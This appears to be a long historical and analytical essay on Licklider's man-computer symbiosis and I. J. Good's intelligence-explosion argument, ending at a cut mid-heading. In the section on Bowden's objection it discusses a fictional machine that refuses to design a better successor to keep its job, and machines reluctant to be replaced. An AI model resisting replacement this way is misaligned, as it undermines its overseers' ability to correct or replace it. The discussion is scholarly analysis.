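A sevenfold gain would be very large by the standards of ordinary technology, though far below the 10,000 to 1 of Ashby's comparison. A faster computer could not increase it further, because the person would be the slow part of the system. A larger gain would require the machine to take over some of the 15 per cent left to the person.

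The calculation assumes that people go on attempting the same tasks. Licklider gives a reason to doubt this, admitting that he chose problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he had the intellectual ability to solve them. If plotting and calculation had been quicker, he might have chosen better problems, and a count of finished tasks would miss that benefit. This possibility is stronger support than the 85 per cent figure for his hope that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought", but he does not measure the benefit.

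### The division of labour

Licklider writes that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices". They make errors and take in information slowly, but their nervous systems do many things at once. Computers are fast and accurate but perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time. He bases the division of labour on this contrast, though he concedes that generalising about computers is risky when their capabilities increase almost daily.

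People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", and supply the motivation. They would form hypotheses, think of mechanisms and procedures, and judge the results. In one of Licklider's examples, a person remembers that someone did possibly relevant work in about 1947 and has an idea which journal published it. The computer could then search for the paper. It would also turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs in whatever form the person requested. If there was enough evidence for a formal statistical analysis, it could make elementary evaluations of possible actions.

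Licklider also assigned rare cases to people. He pointed out that the combined probability of many unlikely events can be too large to neglect, even if each one hardly seems worth its own program. If a system faces 1,000 independent hazards, each with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, at least one will occur on nearly one day in ten. A program that ignored them all would often fail, so Licklider wanted a person present to handle the cases it didn't cover.

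Licklider allowed the roles of person and computer to overlap. Both might recall relevant precedents, and the computer might suggest the action that the person already favoured. Computers would also do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as they usefully could, though with "a clearly secondary status". His list describes the machines he expected in the near future, and he does not argue that any of the tasks he gave to people must stay with them.

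### Building the partnership

None of this equipment existed in 1960, and Licklider devotes about half of the paper to what was missing. The first obstacle was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. His solution was time-sharing, in which a computer works briefly on one user's program and then moves on to the next, so quickly that each user seems to have the machine alone. If each person needs one second of computing in every thirty, one computer can serve about 30 people, ignoring the time spent switching between them. Licklider imagined that in 10 or 15 years there would be a "thinking center" combining a library with shared computers, and then a network of such centres.

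The library would still need books, because storing any appreciable part of the technical literature in a computer would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Licklider therefore proposed keeping only the most compact parts, such as numerical data and references, in the computer. His caution fit the period. He told Aspray and Norberg that when John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, asked for a memory of about a million bits (roughly 125 kilobytes), people in charge at MIT thought the request preposterous.

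The computer also had to find things quickly. Licklider recommended his colleague Edward Fredkin's trie memory, which stores a word as a path through a series of registers. Each register has a cell for every possible character, and the cell can hold the address of another register. To look up "man", the computer goes to the first register, reads the address in the cell for *m*, follows it to the next register and reads the cell for *a*, then does the same for *n*, and finds a marker for the end of the word. "Manual" uses the same first three steps and then continues.

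Looking up a word in a trie takes about one step per letter, no matter how many words are stored, while searching an unsorted list takes longer as the list grows. A small trie wastes space because most of its cells are empty, but a large one wastes less because many words share the same beginnings. A trie also helps people who only partly remember a name. If there is no entry for Egan, J. P., they can go back a step or two and find Egan, James.

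Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both write and draw. The person would sketch a rough graph or table, and the computer would tidy it up. Teams, such as officers directing aircraft, would also need a large wall display so that everyone could see the same situation.

Licklider took speech seriously as a way to communicate with computers because generals were unlikely to leave their work to learn to type. A commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. Company presidents had more time, so Licklider expected them to want a symbiotic computer only as a hobby.

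Licklider's discussion of speech contains an early example of computers speeding up their own development. Two or three years earlier, specialists had expected to wait 10 or 15 years for a machine that could recognise a sizeable vocabulary. Now that computers could analyse speech signals, some thought five years might be enough. This was too optimistic. In 1976, Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, recognised about 1,000 words, and only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar. Computers did speed up the research, but faster calculation did not remove some difficult problems.

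### Giving a computer a goal

Licklider thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle. Compilers such as FORTRAN, which translate algebra-like formulas into machine instructions, had narrowed it, but a deeper difference remained. In Licklider's terms, people usually give one another "goals", saying what to achieve and how to recognise success but leaving the method open, whereas they had to give computers "courses", which set out every step in the correct order.

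An instruction that states a goal has the same form as the problem Ashby gives his amplifier. Licklider saw two ways to enable computers to follow such instructions. One was to write programs that find their own methods, such as hill-climbing programs, which try small changes and keep those that bring them closer to the goal. The other was to prepare many short routines that an operator could call by name and combine like words in a sentence. He thought the second was simpler and would probably come sooner, but researchers had neglected it because no existing computer could make good use of such a language.

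An operator who strings routines together still decides how to do the job, whereas a program that finds its own method takes over some of that work. Licklider had listed thinking of procedures among the human tasks. He expected such programs to succeed eventually and called the implications "far-reaching", but he did not revise his division of labour to allow for them. His position is consistent if he meant the division only for the interim, and it suggests that the interim might end with the machine taking over one human task after another.

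### Putting money into it

In October 1962 Licklider became the first director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, where he could pay other people to build what he had described. Taylor writes in his preface to *In Memoriam* that the office's annual budget was larger than the combined spending of all other government-supported agencies on computer research. The Pentagon had set up the office to improve military command and control. According to Kita, the 1961 study behind it never mentioned time-sharing, yet eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 had projects related to time-sharing. Four of the nine also received money for artificial intelligence.

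Time-sharing already worked on a small scale. Multicians' *History*, written by people connected with a later MIT system, dates a four-user demonstration at MIT to November 1961 and the completion of a system at Licklider's old firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, to September 1962. Licklider remembered the firm's system as mostly a proof that time-sharing could be done, because the computer was so weak that there was little to share.

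Wesley Clark, who designed the computer on which Licklider had first seen the value of interactive displays, objected that a time-shared machine could not support intensive use of such displays. Licklider funded time-sharing anyway, and in the short term users often got a typewriter instead of a screen. He also asked Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his own computer for research on interaction, to use a distant shared one, and Engelbart found the first year very unproductive. Licklider justified his policy on grounds of cost. Kita thinks he also wanted shared stores of information like those of his thinking centres. This fits the 1960 paper, which gives both reasons.

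His first large contract was for Project MAC at MIT. He told Aspray and Norberg that one of the themes he wanted in the proposal was that "computers are as much for communication as they are for calculation". In April 1963 he addressed a memo, *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting* (Licklider, 1963), to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network", his name for the researchers he funded. But he put off connecting their computers because it was hard enough to get each one to run.

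Licklider left in 1964 after only two years, and was modest about what he had achieved. He said he could not point to anything and say "I did that". In so short a time he had funded projects that others had begun, including MIT's time-sharing system, though he did claim to have found good people. Taylor credits him with more, because the office funded the research behind four of the first American doctoral programmes in computer science, at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford.

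Ivan Sutherland, whom Licklider chose as his successor, doubted that the partnership between people and computers would last long. He said that a laboratory then under discussion, where a mathematician would prove theorems with a computer's help, would be useless if somebody built a machine that could prove new theorems by itself. His view was closer to Licklider's than Kita suggests in reading it as a dismissal of symbiosis. Sutherland placed the change "in the distant future", the same phrase Licklider had used in 1960. Licklider's case for building the laboratory depends on how much mathematics people could do with it before then.

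### Thinking with other people

Licklider's 1960 paper is mostly about one person and one computer, but by 1968 he was writing about groups. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968), he and Taylor predict that within a few years people will communicate better through a machine than face to face. Taylor was then directing the ARPA office and had started the project that became the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. Kita points out that the Arpanet's design was more distributed than the network of large shared computers Licklider had imagined.

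Licklider and Taylor define communication as "cooperative modeling". Each person has a mental model of the matter under discussion, but nobody else can inspect it, and it keeps changing, which makes it hard to study. If two engineers agree on the stages of a project and disagree only about how long testing will take, one of them can change a number in his model. If one of them has left testing out, he has to rebuild his model. A model on a shared screen would let both see where they differ, change the model and see the effects.

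Licklider and Taylor's main evidence is a project meeting organised by Engelbart, at which participants used shared screens to call up one another's files. Both men attended, and they thought the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. This was only their impression, as there was no comparison group. Everyone was also in the same room, so the meeting was not evidence that the method works over a distance, although Licklider and Taylor believed it would.

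They also estimated the cost. A console, a share of a processor, storage, a leased line and software came to just under $11 an hour per person if people used their consoles for the whole working month. At a quarter of that use, the figure rose to about $16, which matched their estimate for a day trip by air from Boston to Washington once they had counted the traveller's time. They expected processing costs to halve every two years, from $5 an hour to less than 65 cents in six years. Transmission costs worried them most because they were falling much more slowly.

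About a thousand people already used the half-dozen shared systems that Licklider and Taylor considered truly interactive. The two men called the work of these communities "regenerative" because better computer systems helped people develop applications, and that work in turn helped improve the systems. Computers contributed to better computing through this feedback loop, but every step depended on people.

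They also describe OLIVER, a program that would act for its owner on the network. It would take notes on what he read and bought, learn whom he respected, and handle minor matters without consulting him. In 1960 Licklider had given computers routine calculation, but now he and Taylor were ready to let one apply a person's priorities. They still present programs as supplementing human abilities rather than competing with them, and they do not repeat the concession that machines may eventually think alone.

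They thought the network would be good or bad for society depending on whether being "on line" became a privilege or a right. If only a favoured few had access to "intelligence amplification", the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They were more cheerful about jobs, and joked that unemployment would disappear for ever because new generations of computer would arrive so fast that adapting the software would keep the whole world busy debugging. The joke depends on people still having to do this work.

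## Good: a machine that can design better machines

Licklider and Taylor described computers that help people build better computers, with people doing part of the work in every round. Good asked what would happen if a machine could do all of it. He came close to an answer in 1951 and published it in 1959, but most writers quote it from his 1965 monograph, and some date the idea from then. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the monograph as the origin. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, reasonably credits it with setting out the basic argument, since it contains the definition and the phrase that people now repeat. In the monograph, Good referred readers to three earlier works.

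### From an oracle to an explosion

In 1951 Good reviewed a book of lectures on calculating machines by the mathematical physicist D. R. Hartree. The review appeared in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, a section of the Royal Statistical Society's journal. Hartree had an open mind on the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves, which Good took to mean handling symbols "in a non-predictable but useful manner". Good answered that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though inconveniently, because the task was to find a suitable program. He added that random numbers in the machine's memory would make it unpredictable. Turing had made much the same point about Hartree's question a year earlier.

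Good added that a machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He thought a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming".

Good didn't explain why he drew the line at machines that write their own programs. He probably reasoned that a programmer who must foresee every case limits the machine to what he can foresee, while a machine that writes its own programs doesn't have that limit. But he should have drawn the line more carefully, because by the end of the 1950s compilers such as FORTRAN's were producing machine instructions, and nobody thought them cleverer than programmers. Good must have meant a machine that works out for itself how to solve a problem.

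In the review, Good describes a machine overtaking people but not an intelligence explosion. He remarks that such speculations would not suit Hartree's matter-of-fact style. In 1962, however, he cited this page of the review as an earlier source for the idea of explosive progress, so he evidently came to see it as where the idea began.

The missing step appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a report that IBM published in June of that year, based on a lecture Good gave there the previous December. The report discusses the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn categories without a programmer's definitions. Good wrote that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can put it to work "designing an even better machine". In his view, an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and machines would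 take over all the problems of science and technology, so people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Good added the idea that the machine produces another machine, which can then replace it and produce another in turn. His 1959 version also requires less of the first machine than his 1965 version does, because the machine only has to be good enough at design, whatever its other limitations.

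Elsewhere in the report, Good defined learning in a way that helps to explain how improvements might build on one another. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience and tends to improve it. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called type II. If experience improves that method too, the organisation is doing type II learning, and the series can continue. A chess player who changes his openings after a run of losses is learning. If he also discovers that he corrects his faults sooner by going over his losses with a stronger player, he has improved his way of learning. Good applied the idea to the layers of the brain's cortex, but it also fits what later writers call recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its ability to improve itself.

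### From a lizard to Newton

The 1959 argument begins with a machine that is already good enough to design better ones. In his 1962 essay, published in a collection of "partly-baked ideas", Good tried to show how people might build such a machine. He observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. He seems to have meant a capacity to learn, because he said the lizard would be totally unable to play draughts.

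Good thought the remaining steps were mostly a matter of money. A lizard is handicapped by its small brain, so people who could build the lizard machine could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence "at many times the expense". For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and "far more economical".

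Good's evolutionary figure supports this less than it seems to. A million years is a tiny part of the history of life, which suggests that natural selection didn't have to change very much to turn an early human into a modern one. But the step from lizard to baby covers more than 300 million years, the time since the ancestors of lizards and mammals separated. Time is in any case a poor measure of how hard a step would be for engineers, since evolution wasn't directed at producing mathematicians.

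The claim that size makes up the difference is also doubtful, as Good discussed in his notes. He wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large. That might explain why people are not more intelligent than they are, but he preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. The head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, and the body about as tall as the bones can support. If these are the real limits, they don't apply to a machine. Good also passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones, which is a problem for a plan that begins with a lizard.

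Teaching the machine about its own construction is the most original part of the essay. An educated Newton would still know nothing about electronics, and no human prodigy has had the plans of his own brain or been able to enlarge it. The machine would have both advantages. It also makes sense to ask for a more economical design as well as a larger one, because the savings could buy more components. If each component were a tenth of the price, the same budget would buy ten times as many.

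At this stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". A note defines "explosive" as far faster than ever before in any science. He expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine, with human scientists perhaps playing only a minor part. This conclusion is more modest than the one he reached in 1965. An intelligence explosion requires machines to keep designing better machines, but a thousand tireless Newtons would greatly speed up science even if none of them ever designed one.

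Good also considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. If it did, he thought, people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs little intelligence and a huge memory. The main hope for explosive progress would then lie with "specially bred men and women". He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but added that there might be one until the artificially bred geniuses worked on the problem. The breeding scheme has aged badly, but it shows that his reasoning applied to any designers better than the existing ones, not just electronic ones.

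The volume printed an objection directly after the essay, in a bracketed note signed "A. Ed.", presumably by an associate editor. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. This is a poor example, because the most likely reason for the lack of progress is that there was nothing to find. But the general point is sound, because how fast science advances depends partly on the problems, and intelligence can't shorten an experiment that has to run for thirty years.

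### The argument of 1965

In the monograph, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the next sentence he argued that such a machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

This definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that wrote poor poetry could still start an explosion if it were good enough at designing machines. The definition may also be too weak for the argument, because it compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person designs a computer. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, took thousands of engineers and programmers, and a machine could surpass each of them without being able to do what they did together. Requiring the machine to "far" surpass any person narrows this gap, and running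 several copies of it could narrow the gap further. In 1962 Good had pointed out that machines could communicate directly, without the slow medium of speech that committees depend on.

Good also considered what should count as surpassing people. In ordinary chess a machine might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He therefore suggested shuffling White's back row before each game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours, and giving Black the mirror image. He said this gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. A program couldn't easily memorise openings for them all, so it would have to play well. Good's count is correct, since there are 16 ways to place the bishops and 180 ways to arrange the other six pieces, and half of the resulting 2,880 arrangements are left-right reflections of the other half.

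Designing a machine takes imagination, which people in the 1960s usually regarded as the human contribution. Good agreed that people were then more imaginative than machines, but he thought that much of what looks like imagination in chess can become routine. Ideas that an amateur needs imagination to find are routine for a master, so a machine that had them might seem imaginative even to its programmer. This supports his case that machines could do familiar design work, but it gives less support to the idea that they could design a new kind of machine, because experts would have no routine to pass on.

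Set out in full, the argument runs as follows. Good did not state the steps in italics.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. *People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.* A much better designer could therefore design a better machine.
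5. *The machine does design a better one, and somebody or something builds it.*
6. *Better designs keep coming, so each new machine can improve on itself by a worthwhile amount.*
7. *Designing, building and testing each new machine doesn't take too long.*
8. So if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion is conditional on people building the first machine, and his argument doesn't show that they ever will. He spent most of the monograph on a theory of the brain that he hoped would help them build it.

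Good's argument depends more than it appears to on the assumption that people designed the first machine. A machine that designs better than people can't necessarily design something better than itself. But if the machine is the best that people could design, and it designs far better than they do, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. However, Good expected people to teach the machine much as they teach a child, so its abilities would come partly from its education. A better-designed machine might therefore need a long education before it surpassed the first.

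Good says in a single sentence that the machine "could" design better machines and that an explosion "would" then follow. This assumes that the machine would actually be used to design them. Its owners might keep it busy with medicine, a government might forbid it to work on successors, or the machine might decline. Competition makes it likely that somebody would eventually try, which is probably why the assumption seemed too obvious to mention. But it depends on how firms and governments behave, and it doesn't follow from the definition of ultraintelligence.

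An endless series of better machines doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, with each gain half the last. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good needed the gains to hold up for long enough to leave people far behind. In 1962 he had given his odds against a ceiling, but in the 1965 passage he wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

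The time each round takes matters just as much, because thinking is only part of making a machine. If design takes two years and building and testing take one, a machine that could design instantly would cut the round from three years to one. Every later round would still take a year unless the machine also found faster ways to build and test. Good expected electronic components to be about a million times as fast as the brain, which would speed up the thinking. In 1962 he had also imagined efficient robots designed by the main machines, and these might speed up the building. He did not combine the two in an estimate of how long a round would take.

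### Bowden's objection and the machine that refuses

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had sold some of Britain's earliest commercial computers, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good heard a similar remark at an engineering meeting and took it as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine capable of only ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

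Good gives no calculation for the doubling. If he meant twice as many artificial neurons, his own report that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one is a reason for doubt. He jokes that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Whales haven't designed anything that would show this, but designing things would be hard for them without hands.

The exact multiple hardly matters to the dispute with Bowden, because ultraintelligence could be well worth buying even at a thousand times the cost of ordinary intelligence. The usual method doesn't produce it at any price. Good's argument depended on the premise that a human-level machine can be extended, while a human brain can't. Bowden's comparison was incomplete even at the human level. Each new person needs about twenty years of education, whereas the owners of one trained machine could copy what it had learned into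 others.

Good mentioned another objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He had given the same answer in 1962, when he suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself by becoming larger.

This removes the motive in the story, since the machine keeps its job. It may not satisfy a machine that wants to stay as it is, because a series of small changes that leaves it unrecognisable might be as unwelcome as a replacement. Adding equipment may also be a slower way to improve than starting again with a better design. So the explosion could still happen if machines were reluctant to build their own replacements, but perhaps more slowly. The reply also changes the argument from one about machines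 that build successors to one about a machine that rebuilds itself.

Good wrote in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might be able to feel pleasure and pain. The missile example is enough to answer the objection that a machine can't want anything, so nothing would drive it to design a successor. A missile corrects its course towards a target whether or not it feels anything, and a machine could pursue a better design in the same way.

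### The value of a million Keyneses

Since the first ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive, Good asked what it would be worth. He started from Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, about three years of Britain's national output at the time. Good used this sum as a unit, the keynes. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than one keynes, and because it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he thought a million keynes, or a megakeynes, might not be an extravagant estimate.

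Good calculated that a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each, which implies ten billion neurons. Later counts put the human brain at about 86 billion, which would raise the cost to $860 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, and joked that even this might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine".

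A gamble breaks even when the chance of winning multiplied by the prize equals the stake. With a prize of 1,000,000 keynes and a stake of 0.001 keynes, the break-even chance is 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in a billion. The table applies the same rule to other sums, using the exchange rate when Good was writing, $2.80 to the pound.

| Stake | In keynes | In pounds | Chance of success needed to break even |
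|---|---|---|---|
| The most Good expected anyone to pay | 0.001 | £100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Ten billion artificial neurons at $10 each | about 0.36 | about £36 billion | about 1 in 2.8 million |
| One keynes | 1 | £100 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Good stated the chance that would justify spending a thousandth of a keynes, but a widely read online transcription garbles his figure as "108" and adds a note to check the superscript. If the transcriber lost a minus sign, the figure was 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. At that chance, the expected payoff would be ten times the amount spent, so the spending would be justified.

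The calculation is simple, but its result depends almost entirely on the estimates used. A prize of a million keynes is £100,000 trillion, or roughly a hundred thousand years of world output in the 1960s. With a prize that large, almost any project with some chance of success looks worth funding, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Good knew this difficulty well, and elsewhere in the monograph he called estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties in retrieving information.

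The value of the spending also depends on how much it raises the chance of success or how much sooner it brings success. If other people would have built the machine ten years later anyway, a successful investor would have given the world ten extra years' use of it, not its whole value.

The largest omission in Good's calculation is the possibility of a bad outcome, which he acknowledged when he wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain because the human race might become redundant. Suppose a bad outcome would lose a million keynes of value, as much as a good one would add. If a completed machine has a 75 per cent chance of turning out well, its expected value falls to half a million keynes and the chance of success needed to break even doubles to two in a billion. If good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is zero and no chance of success justifies spending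 anything.

Good might have answered with the monograph's opening sentence, which states that human survival depends on building such a machine early. If people will otherwise die out soon, a bad outcome is a much smaller loss, because they were going to lose their future anyway. But he does not argue for this where he states it, and without that claim the case for building the machine depends on the chance that it turns out well.

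## The brain-like machine Good expected

Most of the monograph's 50 or so pages are about how to build an ultraintelligent machine, though Good offered no blueprint. He concentrated on the neural network he expected in the first one and didn't try to guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

In his 1959 report, Good described two ways to design an intelligent machine. Engineers could imitate the physiology of the brain, or they could analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing chess, and write a program to do it. Imitating the brain was attractive partly because people might be able to copy its structure without understanding it, but most researchers were writing programs. Good expected the eventual machine to combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had completely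 analysed, and the networks would do the rest.

### Why the machine would need so many parts

Good estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, had about five billion neurons, though later counts give about 16 billion. Each neuron had thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another, and one speaker at a 1963 meeting suggested 300,000. Good gave electronics a millionfold speed advantage, assuming that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980. But like Licklider, he saw that the brain did far more at once.

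A rough calculation, which Good doesn't give, shows why a fast serial computer might not be enough. If a neuron can fire a thousand times a second, five billion neurons can fire up to five trillion times a second. A computer that simulated one firing at a time, at a billion per second, would be 5,000 times too slow. If it also had to process a thousand synapses separately for each firing, it would be five million times too slow. Real neurons usually fire much less often, so these figures overstate the gap, but they support Good's view that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

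Connecting all the parts would be difficult, so Good suggested using radio. Many of the artificial neurons would contain a tiny transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the machine. Neighbouring neurons would be connected if they were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and a closer match would make the connection stronger. The machine would reinforce a connection by bringing the two frequencies closer together.

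Good wasn't certain that the machine had to be parallel. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may repeat much of its work to guard against errors. A machine with reliable components could skip the repetition and might need far fewer operations. He thought it "just possible" that this would be enough to make parallel operation unnecessary. But he also thought it very wasteful to build a machine in which only a small proportion of components worked at any one time.

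### Thoughts as groups of neurons

Good's theory of the brain starts from the cell assembly, an idea that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. Loterre, an online scientific thesaurus, quotes Hebb's definition of it as a diffuse structure of brain cells "capable of acting briefly as a closed system". In Hebb's theory, neurons that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections, until activity in some of them can set off the rest. The group can then keep itself active briefly after the stimulus ends. In a review of later research, Huyck and Passmore describe the cell assembly more simply as the neural representation of a concept.

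Good assumed that an assembly stays active for about half a second and often represents a word or familiar phrase, so a ten-second sentence takes about 20 assemblies. He estimated the size of an assembly by comparing the brain with a library's punched cards. Each card has *N* positions for holes, and each index term uses *v* of these positions, chosen at random. The card for a document with *m* index terms has the holes for all of them, and one hole can serve several terms. The cards can show the greatest variety when about half the positions have holes, which means (1 − *v*/*N*)ᵐ = ½. Good took *m* as 20, from the game of twenty questions, which gives *v*/*N* as about 0.034, or a thirtieth.

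On this estimate, a word uses about 170 million of the five billion neurons, and each neuron is used for many words, so losing one neuron would hardly matter. Good admitted that the figure was not much better than a guess. He assumed that the brain uses its neurons as economically as a librarian would like to use a card.

Milner (1957), a student of Hebb's, identified a serious flaw in Hebb's original theory. If neurons can only excite one another, activity either dies out or spreads through the whole network. Milner wrote that the network had only two stable levels, "full on" and "full off", and neither could serve as a cell assembly. He therefore added inhibition, by which active neurons stop others from firing. Good added a central control deep in the brain, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. This control would work by negative feedback, inhibiting the inactive parts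 of the cortex more strongly as the cortex became more active.

Good's main addition was the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group of neurons inside an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Together with the current assembly and sensory input, these subassemblies help determine which assembly fires next. They therefore act as a short-term memory of the last 20 or so thoughts.

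Good's example is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of π. In 3.14159265358979, the first 5 comes before a 9, the next before a 3 and the third before an 8, so Aitken could not get the next digit from the last one alone. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part he had learned, the last six always determine the next. For example, the digit after 415926 is 5. Subassemblies that fade at different rates could preserve both which digits came recently and their order. Good pointed out that one could test this by asking the person to recite more slowly. If the pace is slow enough, too many subassemblies will have faded and the recitation should fail.

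Good also used subassemblies to explain dreams, sleepy repetition and sudden inspiration. These explanations are ingenious, but he had no experiment that favoured subassemblies over Milner's alternative, "primed" neurons. These neurons have received some stimulation without firing, and so fire more easily for a few seconds. Good conceded that primed neurons might be enough.

### How much design the network would need

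Subassemblies seemed natural to Good in any large, partly random network. He was therefore tempted to agree with Ashby's *Design for a Brain* that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and possible states. He concluded that money and complexity could replace some ingenuity in design. A well-designed machine with a billion (10⁹) components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, but so might a carelessly designed one with ten trillion (10¹³).

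In 1959 Good had justified starting with random connections on the grounds that a large enough random network would contain every network anyone would ever need. As with Ashby's random sequences, something still has to select the useful network from the useless ones. Ashby's homeostat made this kind of selection, but with only four units. Good relied on reinforcement and gave no estimate of how long it would take in a network of billions of units. His figures of 10⁹ and 10¹³ are illustrations, so they don't show how much carelessness a larger machine could make up for.

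### Remembering as a calculation of probability

Good estimated that a person could learn ten million statements in a lifetime, and he thought a machine could already store that many. Finding the right one was harder, and he thought recall was the part of human memory closest to magic. He treated recall as a form of library search, in which clues take the place of index terms and the mind looks for the most probable memory.

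Suppose a library has recorded 6,400 successful requests, 100 of them for a report on ferries. Before the librarian hears any index terms, the chance that a reader wants this report is 1 in 64. Readers used the term "harbour" in 640 requests, 80 of them for the report, so the term raises the chance to 1 in 8. They used "boat" in 1,280 requests, 80 of them for the report, so "boat" alone raises the chance to 1 in 16.

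The arithmetic is easiest in logarithms to base 2. The starting chance is 1/64, which has a logarithm of −6. "Harbour" makes the report eight times as likely, which adds 3 bits, and "boat" makes it four times as likely, which adds 2. The sum is −1, or a chance of 1 in 2. But readers who mention harbours often mention boats as well, so the two terms partly repeat each other. In this record, only 64 of the 256 requests that used both terms were for the report, or 1 in 4, so we subtract one bit from the sum.

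| Step | Change in bits | Total | Chance that the reader wants the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No index terms | | −6 | 1 in 64 |
| Add "harbour" | +3 | −3 | 1 in 8 |
| Add "boat" as if it were separate evidence | +2 | −1 | 1 in 2 |
| Correct for the overlap | −1 | −2 | 1 in 4 |

For a document *D* and index terms *W*₁ and *W*₂, Good's formula is:

log P(*D* | *W*₁, *W*₂) = log P(*D*) + I(*D* : *W*₁) + I(*D* : *W*₂) − I(*D*, *W*₁, *W*₂)

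The first term on the right is the initial log-probability. The next two are the information from each clue, and the last is the interaction. More clues add interactions among larger groups of clues. Good acknowledged that the equation was only Bayes' theorem in another form, but he liked this form because each term might correspond to something physical. In the brain, the initial log-probability might be the strength of the connection from the central control to an assembly. Shared subassemblies would provide the information from each clue, and subassemblies common to three or more assemblies would provide the interactions.

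Good slightly preferred another version, because the logarithm of a probability is negative and a connection can't easily have a negative strength. This version measures how much a clue reduces the chance that an assembly will *not* fire. Once the central control's contribution is added, it picks out the same assembly.

The size of the brain limits the order of the interactions it can store. If each assembly uses a random thirtieth of five billion neurons, two assemblies share about 5.6 million, six share about seven, and seven share less than one on average. Good therefore put the limit at about the sixth or seventh order. He didn't think this mattered much, because statisticians can usually ignore interactions among many factors.

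Good's evidence that the brain searches in parallel came from word frequencies. One explanation of the pattern in these frequencies works only if the effort of finding the *r*th most common word grows in proportion to log *r*. The thousandth word would then take three times as much effort to find as the tenth, whereas in a word-by-word search through a list it would take a hundred times as much. The evidence is indirect because it depends on that explanation being right.

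A machine couldn't learn all these quantities by counting. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and many sensible pairs never occur in a given sample. In 1953 Good had published a method, based on an idea of Turing's, that uses the number of events seen exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing a new one. If 500 words occur once each in a sample of 10,000 words, the chance that the next word will be new is about 5 per cent. Statistical language programs later widely used this method.

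But the method doesn't indicate which new combinations make sense, so Good also wanted the machine to group similar words into "clumps". Someone who has never heard "ferry" and "fare" together can still connect them, because a ferry resembles a bus and buses charge fares. Good considered forming these clumps one of the most important problems in designing the machine.

### Meaning as a way to save space

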